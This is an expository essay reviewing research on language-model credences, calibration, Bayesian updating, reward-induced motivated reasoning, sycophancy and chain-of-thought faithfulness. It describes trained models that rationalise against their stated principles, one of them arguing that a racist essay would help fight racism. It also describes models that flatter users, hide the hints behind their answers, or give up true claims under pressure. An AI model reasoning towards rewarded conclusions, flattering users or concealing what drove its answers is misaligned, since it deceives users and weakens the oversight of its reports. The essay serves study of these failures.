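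Yamin and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried some extra information about the patient, though mostly a small amount. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the others. The steady shift in choices was clear in nine combinations and reliably absent in only one, Llama on fever.

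Part of the missing information may come from measurement noise. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and a model reasons a little differently each time. If the reported probability is a noisy reading of the belief, the decision will add information even if both come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder allow for this noise by inferring the belief from all 16 outputs, and in their data the decisions of highly capable models added very little. Passing the tests would not prove sincerity either. Yamin and colleagues describe it as closer to a failure to falsify the report, and note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass.

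Models are worse at reporting which consideration most influenced their choices. Freedman and Toni had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two smaller open models choose between pairs of options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. A formula that gave each attribute a fixed weight predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. But the attribute that a model named as most important had the largest influence in the formula only 61.0 per cent of the time. Mismatches were more common when two attributes had similar influence (42 per cent of cases) than when one clearly dominated (11 per cent). Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", because stable priorities guide the choices but the model can report them only in part.

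### Do the probabilities add up?

A credence can guide decisions consistently and still clash with other credences. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for such clashes with 160 items, each of which had exactly one correct label out of three (for example, one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither). They asked for the probability that each label applied and, separately, the probability that it did not. For each label, the two probabilities should add up to 1.

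They compared Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, run without a chain of thought. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by measuring how strongly it predicted "yes" as its next word and by having it write a number.

| System | Average miss from 1 | "Yes" to both (of 480 pairs) | "No" to both (of 480 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
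| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

The two rows for Qwen show errors in opposite directions, even though they come from the same model and the same questions. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from the method of measuring credence, and it isn't obvious which method, if either, captures what the model believes. Jev, the most coherent of the three by this measure, was less coherent when there were more than two possibilities. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against an agent that bet on them.

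Other models do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites findings that larger models break logical and probabilistic axioms less often than smaller ones. It also matters whether the questions are asked in one chat or in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test both and treat coherence within a single chat as the weaker claim. A model that has already written 0.7 for a claim can use that figure to work out 0.3 for the negation. In separate chats it doesn't have its earlier answer, so any agreement has to come from the model itself.

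Consistent decisions also don't guarantee coherent beliefs. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probability of disease a model gave for a patient equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave for each possible finding. If half of all such patients smoke, and the model gives smokers a 40 per cent chance of disease and non-smokers 20 per cent, it should give 30 per cent when it doesn't know whether the patient smokes. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical method trained on real data, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

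### Does the confidence match the results?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence by average squared error. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, an agent that guesses and reports 25 per cent confidence has an expected score of:

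0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The scoring rule penalizes confident errors so heavily that a fairly accurate model can score worse than one that guesses and reports low confidence.

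ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the models with the lowest scores the best calibrated, but squared error also rewards knowing the answers, as it rewarded Carla's forecasts over Ben's. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four types of question. And one volunteer is too few to show how models compare with people.

More recent models are not uniformly better. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit, had models answer questions from supplied material and rate their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98 per cent, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the material was clean and slightly overconfident when irrelevant text buried the evidence. Subtracting 16 points from every rating would correct GPT-5.6 Sol's average, but nearly all its ratings were between 90 and 100, so they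 would still barely help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Reasoning seems to help with that separation. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the chance of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the others. Overconfidence still grew as tasks became harder, because the models' confidence did not fall as fast as their accuracy.

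### Do models learn from evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

Calibration concerns beliefs at one moment, and Bayes' rule concerns how they change. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a test in which a model has to classify a protein by running experiments. They invented the proteins, the experiments and the probabilities connecting them, so a model can't recall the answer.

A small example of this kind shows what it has to do. Suppose a protein is of type A, B or C, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In one experiment, type A glows 20 per cent of the time, type B 60 per cent and type C 90 per cent. The protein glows. Multiplying each prior by the probability of glowing gives:

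A: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10  B: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18  C: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

These add up to 0.46, and dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. Type A has gone from most likely to least likely. If a second, independent experiment has a result that occurs 50 per cent of the time for A and B but 10 per cent of the time for C, the same steps give 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. The order of the experiments does not affect the final probabilities, whereas earlier researchers found that models weigh evidence differently depending on where it appears in the prompt.

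Filbry and colleagues measure errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the correct ones. They chose the direction that penalizes a model for ruling out a hypothesis too soon. After the first experiment, a model that reported 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49 would have a divergence of 0.49, while one that reported 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 would have a divergence of 0.08. Both are wrong about type A by roughly 0.2, but the model that nearly ruled it out would need very strong evidence to correct its error if A was right.

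Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, modern models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler problems and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even in problems with no exact formula. However, the problems supplied the probabilities needed for updating, so the models only had to do the calculation.

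Results are less clear when a model has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) simulated trials and found that large models' beliefs correlated only moderately with Bayesian ones. The models still deviated when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) gave evidence over several turns to seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at estimating hidden quantities but not reliably better at using those estimates to predict what would happen.

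Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent even when nobody knows the correct ones. *BASIL* (2025) collects a model's stated probabilities before and after it sees evidence, and checks the later one against what Bayes' rule derives from the earlier one. Suppose a model gives a claim a prior probability of 0.3, and judges the evidence 80 per cent likely if the claim is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false. It should then move to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63. If it moves to 0.85, it has overreacted to the evidence, given its own estimates.

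A model's beliefs can follow Bayes' rule even if it weighs evidence poorly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model reported beliefs close to those that followed from their own earlier answers. But the likelihood ratio was infinite in 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's responses and 95.6 per cent of the Claude model's, which means the models had treated the evidence as impossible on one of the two hypotheses. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence leads to certainty whatever the prior was, so we can learn little from this agreement about how well the models weigh evidence. The Claude model also gave the lowest possible fairness rating to a person who had judged in the Bayesian way.

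### Holding a belief under pressure

An agent that follows the evidence should also keep its beliefs when it gets no evidence against them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Over 20 turns, the user tried tactics that gave no evidence about the claims themselves: appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that a model trained on text cannot really know anything, and exploiting the model's earlier concessions.

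Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Every model eventually backed down in at least one line of conversation. One DeepSeek model wrote that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some of the newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted personal appeals that had worked on their predecessors. They typically backed down in response to sceptical philosophical arguments, first conceding that their confidence was only a product of training and then withdrawing the claim.

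The criterion was strict, since a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in just one of five runs. If a model had an independent 1 per cent chance of lapsing at each turn, the probability of at least one lapse in those 100 turns would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that the beliefs can give way, but not that they usually do. Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations, and a tired person might also agree to suspend judgement about arithmetic without doubting it.

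### How the findings come apart

Predictable behaviour matters most to an interpretationist, while Herrmann and Levinstein would also want coherence and accuracy. A weak model may therefore have beliefs on one view but not the other. Whichever view is right, a good result on one of these tests does not show that a model would do well on the others.

A program could add 0.1 to its probability for every claim, including negations, and act strictly on the results. One hidden number would predict its decisions, but its probabilities would be incoherent. A model that gives each of its answers a probability of 0.98 and the negation 0.02, and bets accordingly, is predictable and coherent, but it is badly calibrated if it is right only 82 per cent of the time.

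Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose a forecasting program gives the same probabilities of rain as Carla, 90 per cent on half the days and 10 per cent on the others, and is right as often as she is. When asked whether the day will stay dry, it always answers 50 per cent. Half the days are dry, so it is calibrated on both questions. But on a day when it gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 140 per cent instead of 100.

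Good grounds are the hardest of the four to establish from answers alone. On a medical exam where the longest option is correct 80 per cent of the time, a program could give the longest option a credence of 0.8 and divide the rest equally among the others. Its credences would be coherent and calibrated on that exam, and they would predict its choices. But they would not depend on the patient's symptoms, so they would be useless to a doctor who typed in her own list of possible diagnoses. To discover this, an examiner would have to lengthen a wrong option and, separately, change the symptoms, then see which change affected the program's credences.

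## Can an artificial agent reason towards a conclusion it is rewarded for?

People's errors often favour a particular conclusion. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion someone wants to reach shapes how they seek or weigh evidence. For example, a heavy coffee drinker may look for flaws in a study that links coffee to disease, though she would have accepted an equally good study about tea. By contrast, a program that picks the longest answer on a medical exam makes the same mistake whichever disease that answer names. Reinforcement learning rewards an artificial agent more for some conclusions than for others, so it might have an effect similar to motivated reasoning.

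### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer. Researchers who study language models still use her account.

Wanting to be accurate usually makes people think harder. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected to justify their verdicts were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. In other experiments, people who wanted to be accurate were less prone to anchoring. Telling people they will have to justify themselves helps only if they hear it before they see the evidence. It can also backfire if they think a faulty method is the best one. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about a stranger gave more weight to irrelevant details about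 him.

People with a directional goal can't simply believe what they like. Kunda thinks they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Their goal biases which memories and rules they use to build the case, and they don't notice this. For example, experimenters led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. Those who thought introversion desirable were quicker to remember times when they had behaved like introverts. But people's memories also limited what they could believe. In a similar experiment, extraverts rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to think desirable.

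Directional goals also make people scrutinise evidence unevenly. In an experiment by Sherman and Kunda, people read a detailed report of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease progress faster, which was unwelcome to heavy caffeine users. Others read that it slowed the disease down, which was unwelcome to light users. People who had reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones.

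### Why prior beliefs can look like motives

In the 1970s, critics argued that differences in prior belief could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. An experiment on capital punishment shows why this explanation is hard to rule out. Supporters and opponents read two studies, one finding that capital punishment deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its own view.

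Bayes' rule can require the same thing. Suppose a study has an even chance of being sound or flawed. A sound study reports the truth, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. If capital punishment deters crime, the probability that the study finds no deterrence is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it does not deter crime, that probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A finding of no deterrence is therefore 3 to 1 evidence against deterrence.

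A believer with a credence of 0.90 in deterrence has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, which the evidence reduces to 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. A doubter with a credence of 0.10 goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 27, a credence of about 0.04. Both can reach these credences without a motive, by updating correctly, and each is still on the same side as before. Correct updating also leads them to disagree about the quality of the study. The probability that it is sound is now 0.05 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.17 for the believer and 0.45 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.64 for the doubter.

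An agent that weighs evidence unevenly can become confident in a claim even when its evidence is balanced. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.5 and gets ten independent pieces of evidence, five for the claim and five against, each favouring its side by 3 to 1. An even-handed agent would end at 0.5, because the evidence cancels out. If the agent counts the favourable evidence in full and ignores the rest, its odds rise to 3^5, or 243 to 1, and its credence is above 0.99.

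Balanced evidence is therefore a better test than one-sided evidence, because an even-handed agent should end with the same probability it started with, whether that was 0.1 or 0.9. In the capital punishment experiment, people's views became more extreme after they read both studies, which the simple calculation above does not predict. But the experimenters had also supplied criticisms of each study. When people had read only one study and no criticisms, both supporters and opponents moved towards its finding.

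Researchers can also separate motives from beliefs by comparing people who probably have the same beliefs but different stakes. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Among men, caffeine consumption made no such difference. If heavy users had been less convinced because they knew more about caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern.

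*The Fake News Effect* (2020) tests for motivated reasoning with a method that works even if people's prior beliefs differ. Suppose Priya's median estimate is that 40 per cent of immigrants in her country have a degree, so she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A source that either always tells the truth or always says the opposite tells her that the figure is higher. Given her estimate, a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to say this, so she has learned nothing about which kind it is. If she trusts the source more when it says "higher" than when it says "lower", her prior estimate cannot be the reason. People tended to trust politically welcome messages more on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

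Researchers still disagree about how much such experiments prove. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard designs often undermine causal conclusions. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a valid test has to change the motive itself, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly.

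A motive can also affect one belief by changing a related one. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models the tension between what people want to conclude and what is plausible, and points out that beliefs about a politician depend on beliefs about the newspapers that report on him. Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.5 that her mayor is doing well, and a newspaper prints a bad report that should count 4 to 1 against him. Her credence should fall to 0.2. If she dislikes the report and therefore decides that the newspaper is worthless, her credence stays at 0.5. That is the right credence for someone who thinks the newspaper is worthless, so a test of whether her beliefs fit together would not detect that she distrusts the newspaper because she dislikes its report.

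### How rewards for actions could shape beliefs

*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers an explanation for motivated reasoning. If someone goes to a place full of lions and gets mauled, it helps if her brain becomes less likely to choose that plan again. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if her visual system learned from unpleasant results in the same way, she would stop recognising lions and one would eat her. The brain should therefore use this kind of learning for actions and not for perception.

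Some activities mix the two. Someone who suspects that she is behind on her taxes has to open her accounts to find out, and that action has an unpleasant result. If looking at the accounts hurts today and the fine for not looking arrives in six months, she may learn not to look. The essay suggests that motivated reasoning happens when the brain partly treats forming a belief as an action of this sort. The pleasantness of the result could then influence which sources someone decides to read, or how much attention they give to an awkward fact. The essay calls the idea speculative and cites no brain experiments.

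The idea is less speculative for a language model. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a chain of thought, everything the model writes is an action, including a sentence like "The first study is badly designed". If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever text came before a rewarded answer, whether or not the reasoning was good.

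Suppose a model advises clients whether to take £50 now or £80 in a year, and each choice is right for half of them. Careful reasoning finds the right choice 80 per cent of the time for both groups, while one-sided reasoning always concludes "now". If the developers give a reward of 1 for correct advice, the average reward is 0.8 for careful reasoning and 0.5 for one-sided reasoning. If they give it for the answer "now" instead, the averages are 0.5 and 1. Rewarding correct answers works rather like giving the model an accuracy goal, and rewarding a fixed conclusion works rather like giving it a directional goal.

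This explains why the model would reach the rewarded conclusion, but not why it would argue for it. A model could earn the same reward by writing nonsense followed by "now". It is more likely to write an argument, though, because it first learned from human writing, in which people usually give reasons for their conclusions.

### Does motivated reasoning require wants?

One objection is that a language model doesn't want anything, so its reasoning can't be motivated. Some of the evidence for motives in people comes from drug experiments, which can't be run on a model. People who freely argue for a view they reject often move towards that view afterwards. Kunda reports that this does not happen if they have taken a tranquilliser, which suggests that discomfort helps cause the change.

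But even in people, it is unclear how much of the bias comes directly from wanting a conclusion. Kunda defines a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and does not try to explain how the mind represents it. She also suggests that a motive may only make people ask whether the conclusion they want is true. Their ordinary tendency to look for examples that fit whatever idea they are testing could then produce the bias. When experimenters asked people about themselves, the question alone was enough to bias them. Those asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted behaviour, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than those asked whether they were introverted.

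Kunda accepts that if this is all a motive does, motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from reasoning that confirms what someone already expects. She allows that motives might do more, for example by making people ask one hostile question after another about an unwelcome study.

Training could have the same effect as the experimenters' question if it led a model to start from the rewarded conclusion. We can therefore test for something like motivated reasoning in a model without deciding whether it has wants. If the model treats the same evidence differently when developers reward a different conclusion, then the reward has biased its reasoning. The model need not be trying to get a reward, since training is usually over by the time researchers test it.

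### Rewarding one answer and asking for another

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a model to reach one conclusion and then gave it written instructions that called for the opposite. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, in five settings:

| Rewarded in training | Required by the instructions in the test |
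|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Considering the user's intent and avoiding harm |
| Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending a larger payoff later | Recommending a smaller payoff now |
| Recommending a smaller payoff now | Recommending a larger payoff later |

Training had ten rounds. In each round, the model generated 16 responses to every question, and the training procedure reinforced the response with the highest score and discouraged the one with the lowest. In the last four settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama scored how fully the response complied. Responses also lost points for bad formatting, but the scores did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

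Howe and Carroll then tested the model on about 60 new questions in each setting. The instructions now included a "constitution", a list of principles that the model was told to apply before answering. In all five settings, the more training the model had received, the less often it followed the principles. It usually tried to justify its answer rather than just ignore them. A model trained to comply with harmful requests argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because it would make people angry and so help to combat racism. Another model, whose instructions favoured long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff, arguing that the user might not need the later one in a year.

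To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, rate the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The ratings rose steadily as training continued. To check the ratings, one of them scored 50 responses from a late round of the last setting. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point of each other in 46. In one case, they were at opposite ends of the scale.

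They also divided the scores into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5) and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.80. If each rater had put half the responses in each group, they would have agreed on 50 per cent by chance, and this kappa would mean they agreed on 90 per cent.

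### What the training experiment shows

This experiment comes close to what Merola asked for. Howe and Carroll trained copies of one model on the same kinds of questions, but rewarded some for recommending safe options and others for recommending risky ones. Each copy then defended the kind of option it had been rewarded for recommending. An experimenter cannot start with identical people, because they arrive with years of different experience.

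Training might have led the models to believe that safe options are better, instead of giving them anything like a motive to recommend them. But that belief does not explain why a model would misread a principle so that it seemed to support the safe option. A model that simply disagreed with its instructions could have said that the principles favoured the risky option but that it recommended the safe one anyway.

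The test's format may have encouraged such misreadings, however. In the four settings without harmful requests, Howe and Carroll told the model to state what it thought was the right answer before going through the principles. Anyone who commits to an answer before discussing it is likely to defend it. They also tried telling the model to follow the principles without stating an answer first. The model then followed them more often, but motivated reasoning still increased with training in most settings, though less smoothly.

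The ratings are harder to interpret. Gemini's input included the principles and the model's reasoning, which usually showed whether the model was about to disobey. If Gemini tended to give disobedient responses high scores, the ratings would rise as obedience fell, even if the quality of the reasoning stayed the same. The ratings did follow obedience closely. The author's scores do not rule out this explanation, because the author could also have tended to score disobedient responses higher. One check would be to have Gemini rate equally one-sided arguments that end in the answer the principles require. If those received low scores, the ratings would mostly be measuring disobedience.

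Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they give no margins of error, and they say they did many other training runs that they do not report. The trend appears in all five settings, which makes a fluke less likely, but its size is uncertain. They also found that one-sided reasoning can lead a weak automated reviewer to approve answers it would otherwise have rejected, though this rarely happened with a stronger reviewer.

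All the rewards in this experiment favoured the behaviour that the instructions later prohibited. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train a model this way. They don't know what would happen if only 5 per cent of the rewards were misplaced. The model might reason badly 5 per cent of the time, or it might ignore the bad examples.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a more realistic example of misplaced reward. A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Howe and Carroll mention it as a tendency that developers can accidentally create with imperfect rewards.

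Rewarding a model for users' approval could easily train it to agree with them even when they are wrong. Suppose users state an opinion with each question and are right 70 per cent of the time. They always approve of answers that agree with them, and approve of 40 per cent of answers that correct them. A model that always gave the right answer would win approval 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82 per cent of the time, while one that always agreed would win it 100 per cent of the time. Training would therefore favour flattery, even though nobody intended to reward it.

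A model can agree with a user without being sycophantic, because the user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose users are right 70% of the time. With no other information, the model should have a credence of 0.7 in a user's opinion. If it also had independent evidence of 9 to 1 against that opinion, its odds should be 7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27, a credence of about 0.21, and it should disagree. To separate the effect of evidence from that of approval, a researcher could attribute the same opinion to a stranger who is right as often as the user. If the model agreed with the user more than with the stranger, the opinion's value as evidence could not explain the difference.

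Experiments that put a hint in the question do not always make this distinction. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) could often use a small model's internal numbers to predict, before it wrote any reasoning, whether it would switch to a hinted answer. But they count every such switch as motivated reasoning, even when the hint was an expert's opinion and deferring to it might have been sensible.

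A model can give a sycophantic answer without motivated reasoning, just as a waiter can praise a customer's choice of wine without having thought about the wine. The model could agree with a user while continuing to act on the opposite view. Reward has affected its reasoning only if it treats the evidence differently, for example by finding flaws in a study when the user dislikes the result but not when the user likes it.

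### Giving a model a side

Researchers can also push a model towards a conclusion without training it, by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, tested eight models with eight such personas, based on political and social characteristics. The models had to tell true headlines from false ones and evaluate numerical evidence. With a persona, they were up to 9 per cent worse at judging headlines than without one.

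The larger effect involved evidence about gun control. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned carrying handguns, and in 80 of 100 cities that did not. More cities improved with a ban, but a smaller proportion of them did (67 per cent against 80 per cent). A supporter of gun control might stop at the first comparison, while an opponent would have a reason to work out the proportions. Dash and colleagues found that models with political personas were up to 90 per cent more likely to evaluate such evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. At that maximum, a model that was right 40 per cent of the time when the answer was unwelcome would be right 76 per cent of the time when it was welcome. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

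The headline result is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than the gun control task. A persona with different political beliefs may reasonably find different headlines plausible, just as the believer and the doubter disagreed about whether a study was sound. Personas can also impair a model's reasoning on subjects unrelated to them. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models scored 33 per cent lower on average when they answered as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. Neither explanation works as well for the gun control task, because the correct reading of a table of numbers does not depend on the reader's politics, and a general loss of ability would not favour one side.

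A model that answers as a partisan may still be imitating motivated reasoning rather than engaging in it, just as a model might anchor only because it has learned to predict people who do. The difference may not matter to a company that uses the answers, but a model that was only imitating should be able to read the table correctly once it stops answering as a partisan.

### When the models did not behave like people

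Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found no such resemblance to people. They repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models, mostly without personas. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law did not.

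Pate and colleagues compared the models' average opinions in each version of an experiment with people's, using Kendall's tau. This is 1 if the models and the people rank the versions in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough for a comparison in all four experiments:

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Taxes and education |
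|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

No model consistently resembled people. Asking for reasons did not change this, nor did giving some models demographic descriptions in the fracking experiment.

These results do not refute those of Dash and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Dash and colleagues checked whether models got more answers right when the truth suited their persona, while Pate and colleagues checked whether models' opinions changed in the same pattern as people's. A model that was biased in some other way would therefore also have scored badly in the second study. It is also unclear how a model without a persona should respond when told it will have to justify its party affiliation, since it has no party. Pate and colleagues' results do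 show that a prompt can give people a directional goal without giving a model one.

### Would larger models do the same?

The evidence that reward produces one-sided reasoning comes from a model far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026. Howe and Carroll see no reason why other models should behave differently, but they acknowledge that some kinds of training might make a model less susceptible. They also chose tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. If a task required many steps, one-sided reasoning might lead to answers that earned no reward.

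A more capable model may be better at noticing that its argument misreads a principle, but it may also be better at building a case that a neutral observer would accept. Kunda thought the need to build such a case was the main limit on motivated reasoning in people. *Bayesian or biased?* compared how people changed their political beliefs with what Bayes' rule required. People who did better on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem came closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that they used their ability to defend their own side. This is somewhat encouraging, but nobody had trained those people by rewarding them for one conclusion.

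In a direct test, a researcher would reward two copies of a large model for opposite conclusions. The researcher would record each copy's credence in a new claim on the same subject, then show both copies the same ten pieces of evidence, five on each side and all equally strong. Training may have given the copies different starting credences, but the evidence should not push them further apart.

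## Are the reasons a model gives the reasons behind its answer?

Howe and Carroll's models wrote arguments for whichever answer their training had rewarded. Someone who read only one of those arguments could easily have assumed it was the reason behind the answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought shows what produced the answer. It is separate from soundness, which is whether the reasoning is good. Suppose someone asks a model whether 51 is prime. If the model writes that 51 is prime because it ends in 1, and that rule did produce its answer, the chain of thought is faithful but unsound. Now suppose the prompt includes an answer key that lists 51 as not prime. The model might copy that answer and write that 51 is not prime because it equals 3 × 17. This reasoning is sound but unfaithful, because the answer came from the key and not from the arithmetic.

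Researchers can change something in the prompt and see whether the model's answer and written reasons change with it, since they can't just look up its real reasons.

### Asking the same question twice

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing a test of this kind in 2023. They showed that a suggestion in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought.

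In Young's version, the researcher first asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, she counts the hint as having influenced it. Finally, she checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

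If hints change 30 answers out of 100, and the model acknowledges the hint in 21 of those 30, its acknowledgement rate is 70 per cent. The questions on which its answer didn't change don't affect the rate.

Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answer, so a few of these switches may be accidental. But an accidental switch could be to any option, and in a similar test Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one.

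Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Young reports that Claude acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. These models acknowledged such hints 69.7 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained very little of the difference.

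DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8 per cent in Young's, almost double the earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

It also does not account for how often hints change a model's answers. Hints changed 22.4 per cent of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers and 44.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's. Qwen acknowledged the hint in 68.3 per cent of its changed answers, a much higher rate than Seed's, but each model switched without acknowledging the hint on roughly 14 per cent of all hinted questions.

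### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young classified the same responses in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
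|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden label gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by one method and the highest by the other. If a model writes that the professor favours B but that it will work the problem out for itself, and then chooses B, the phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but a judge assessing whether the reasoning relied on the professor may not.

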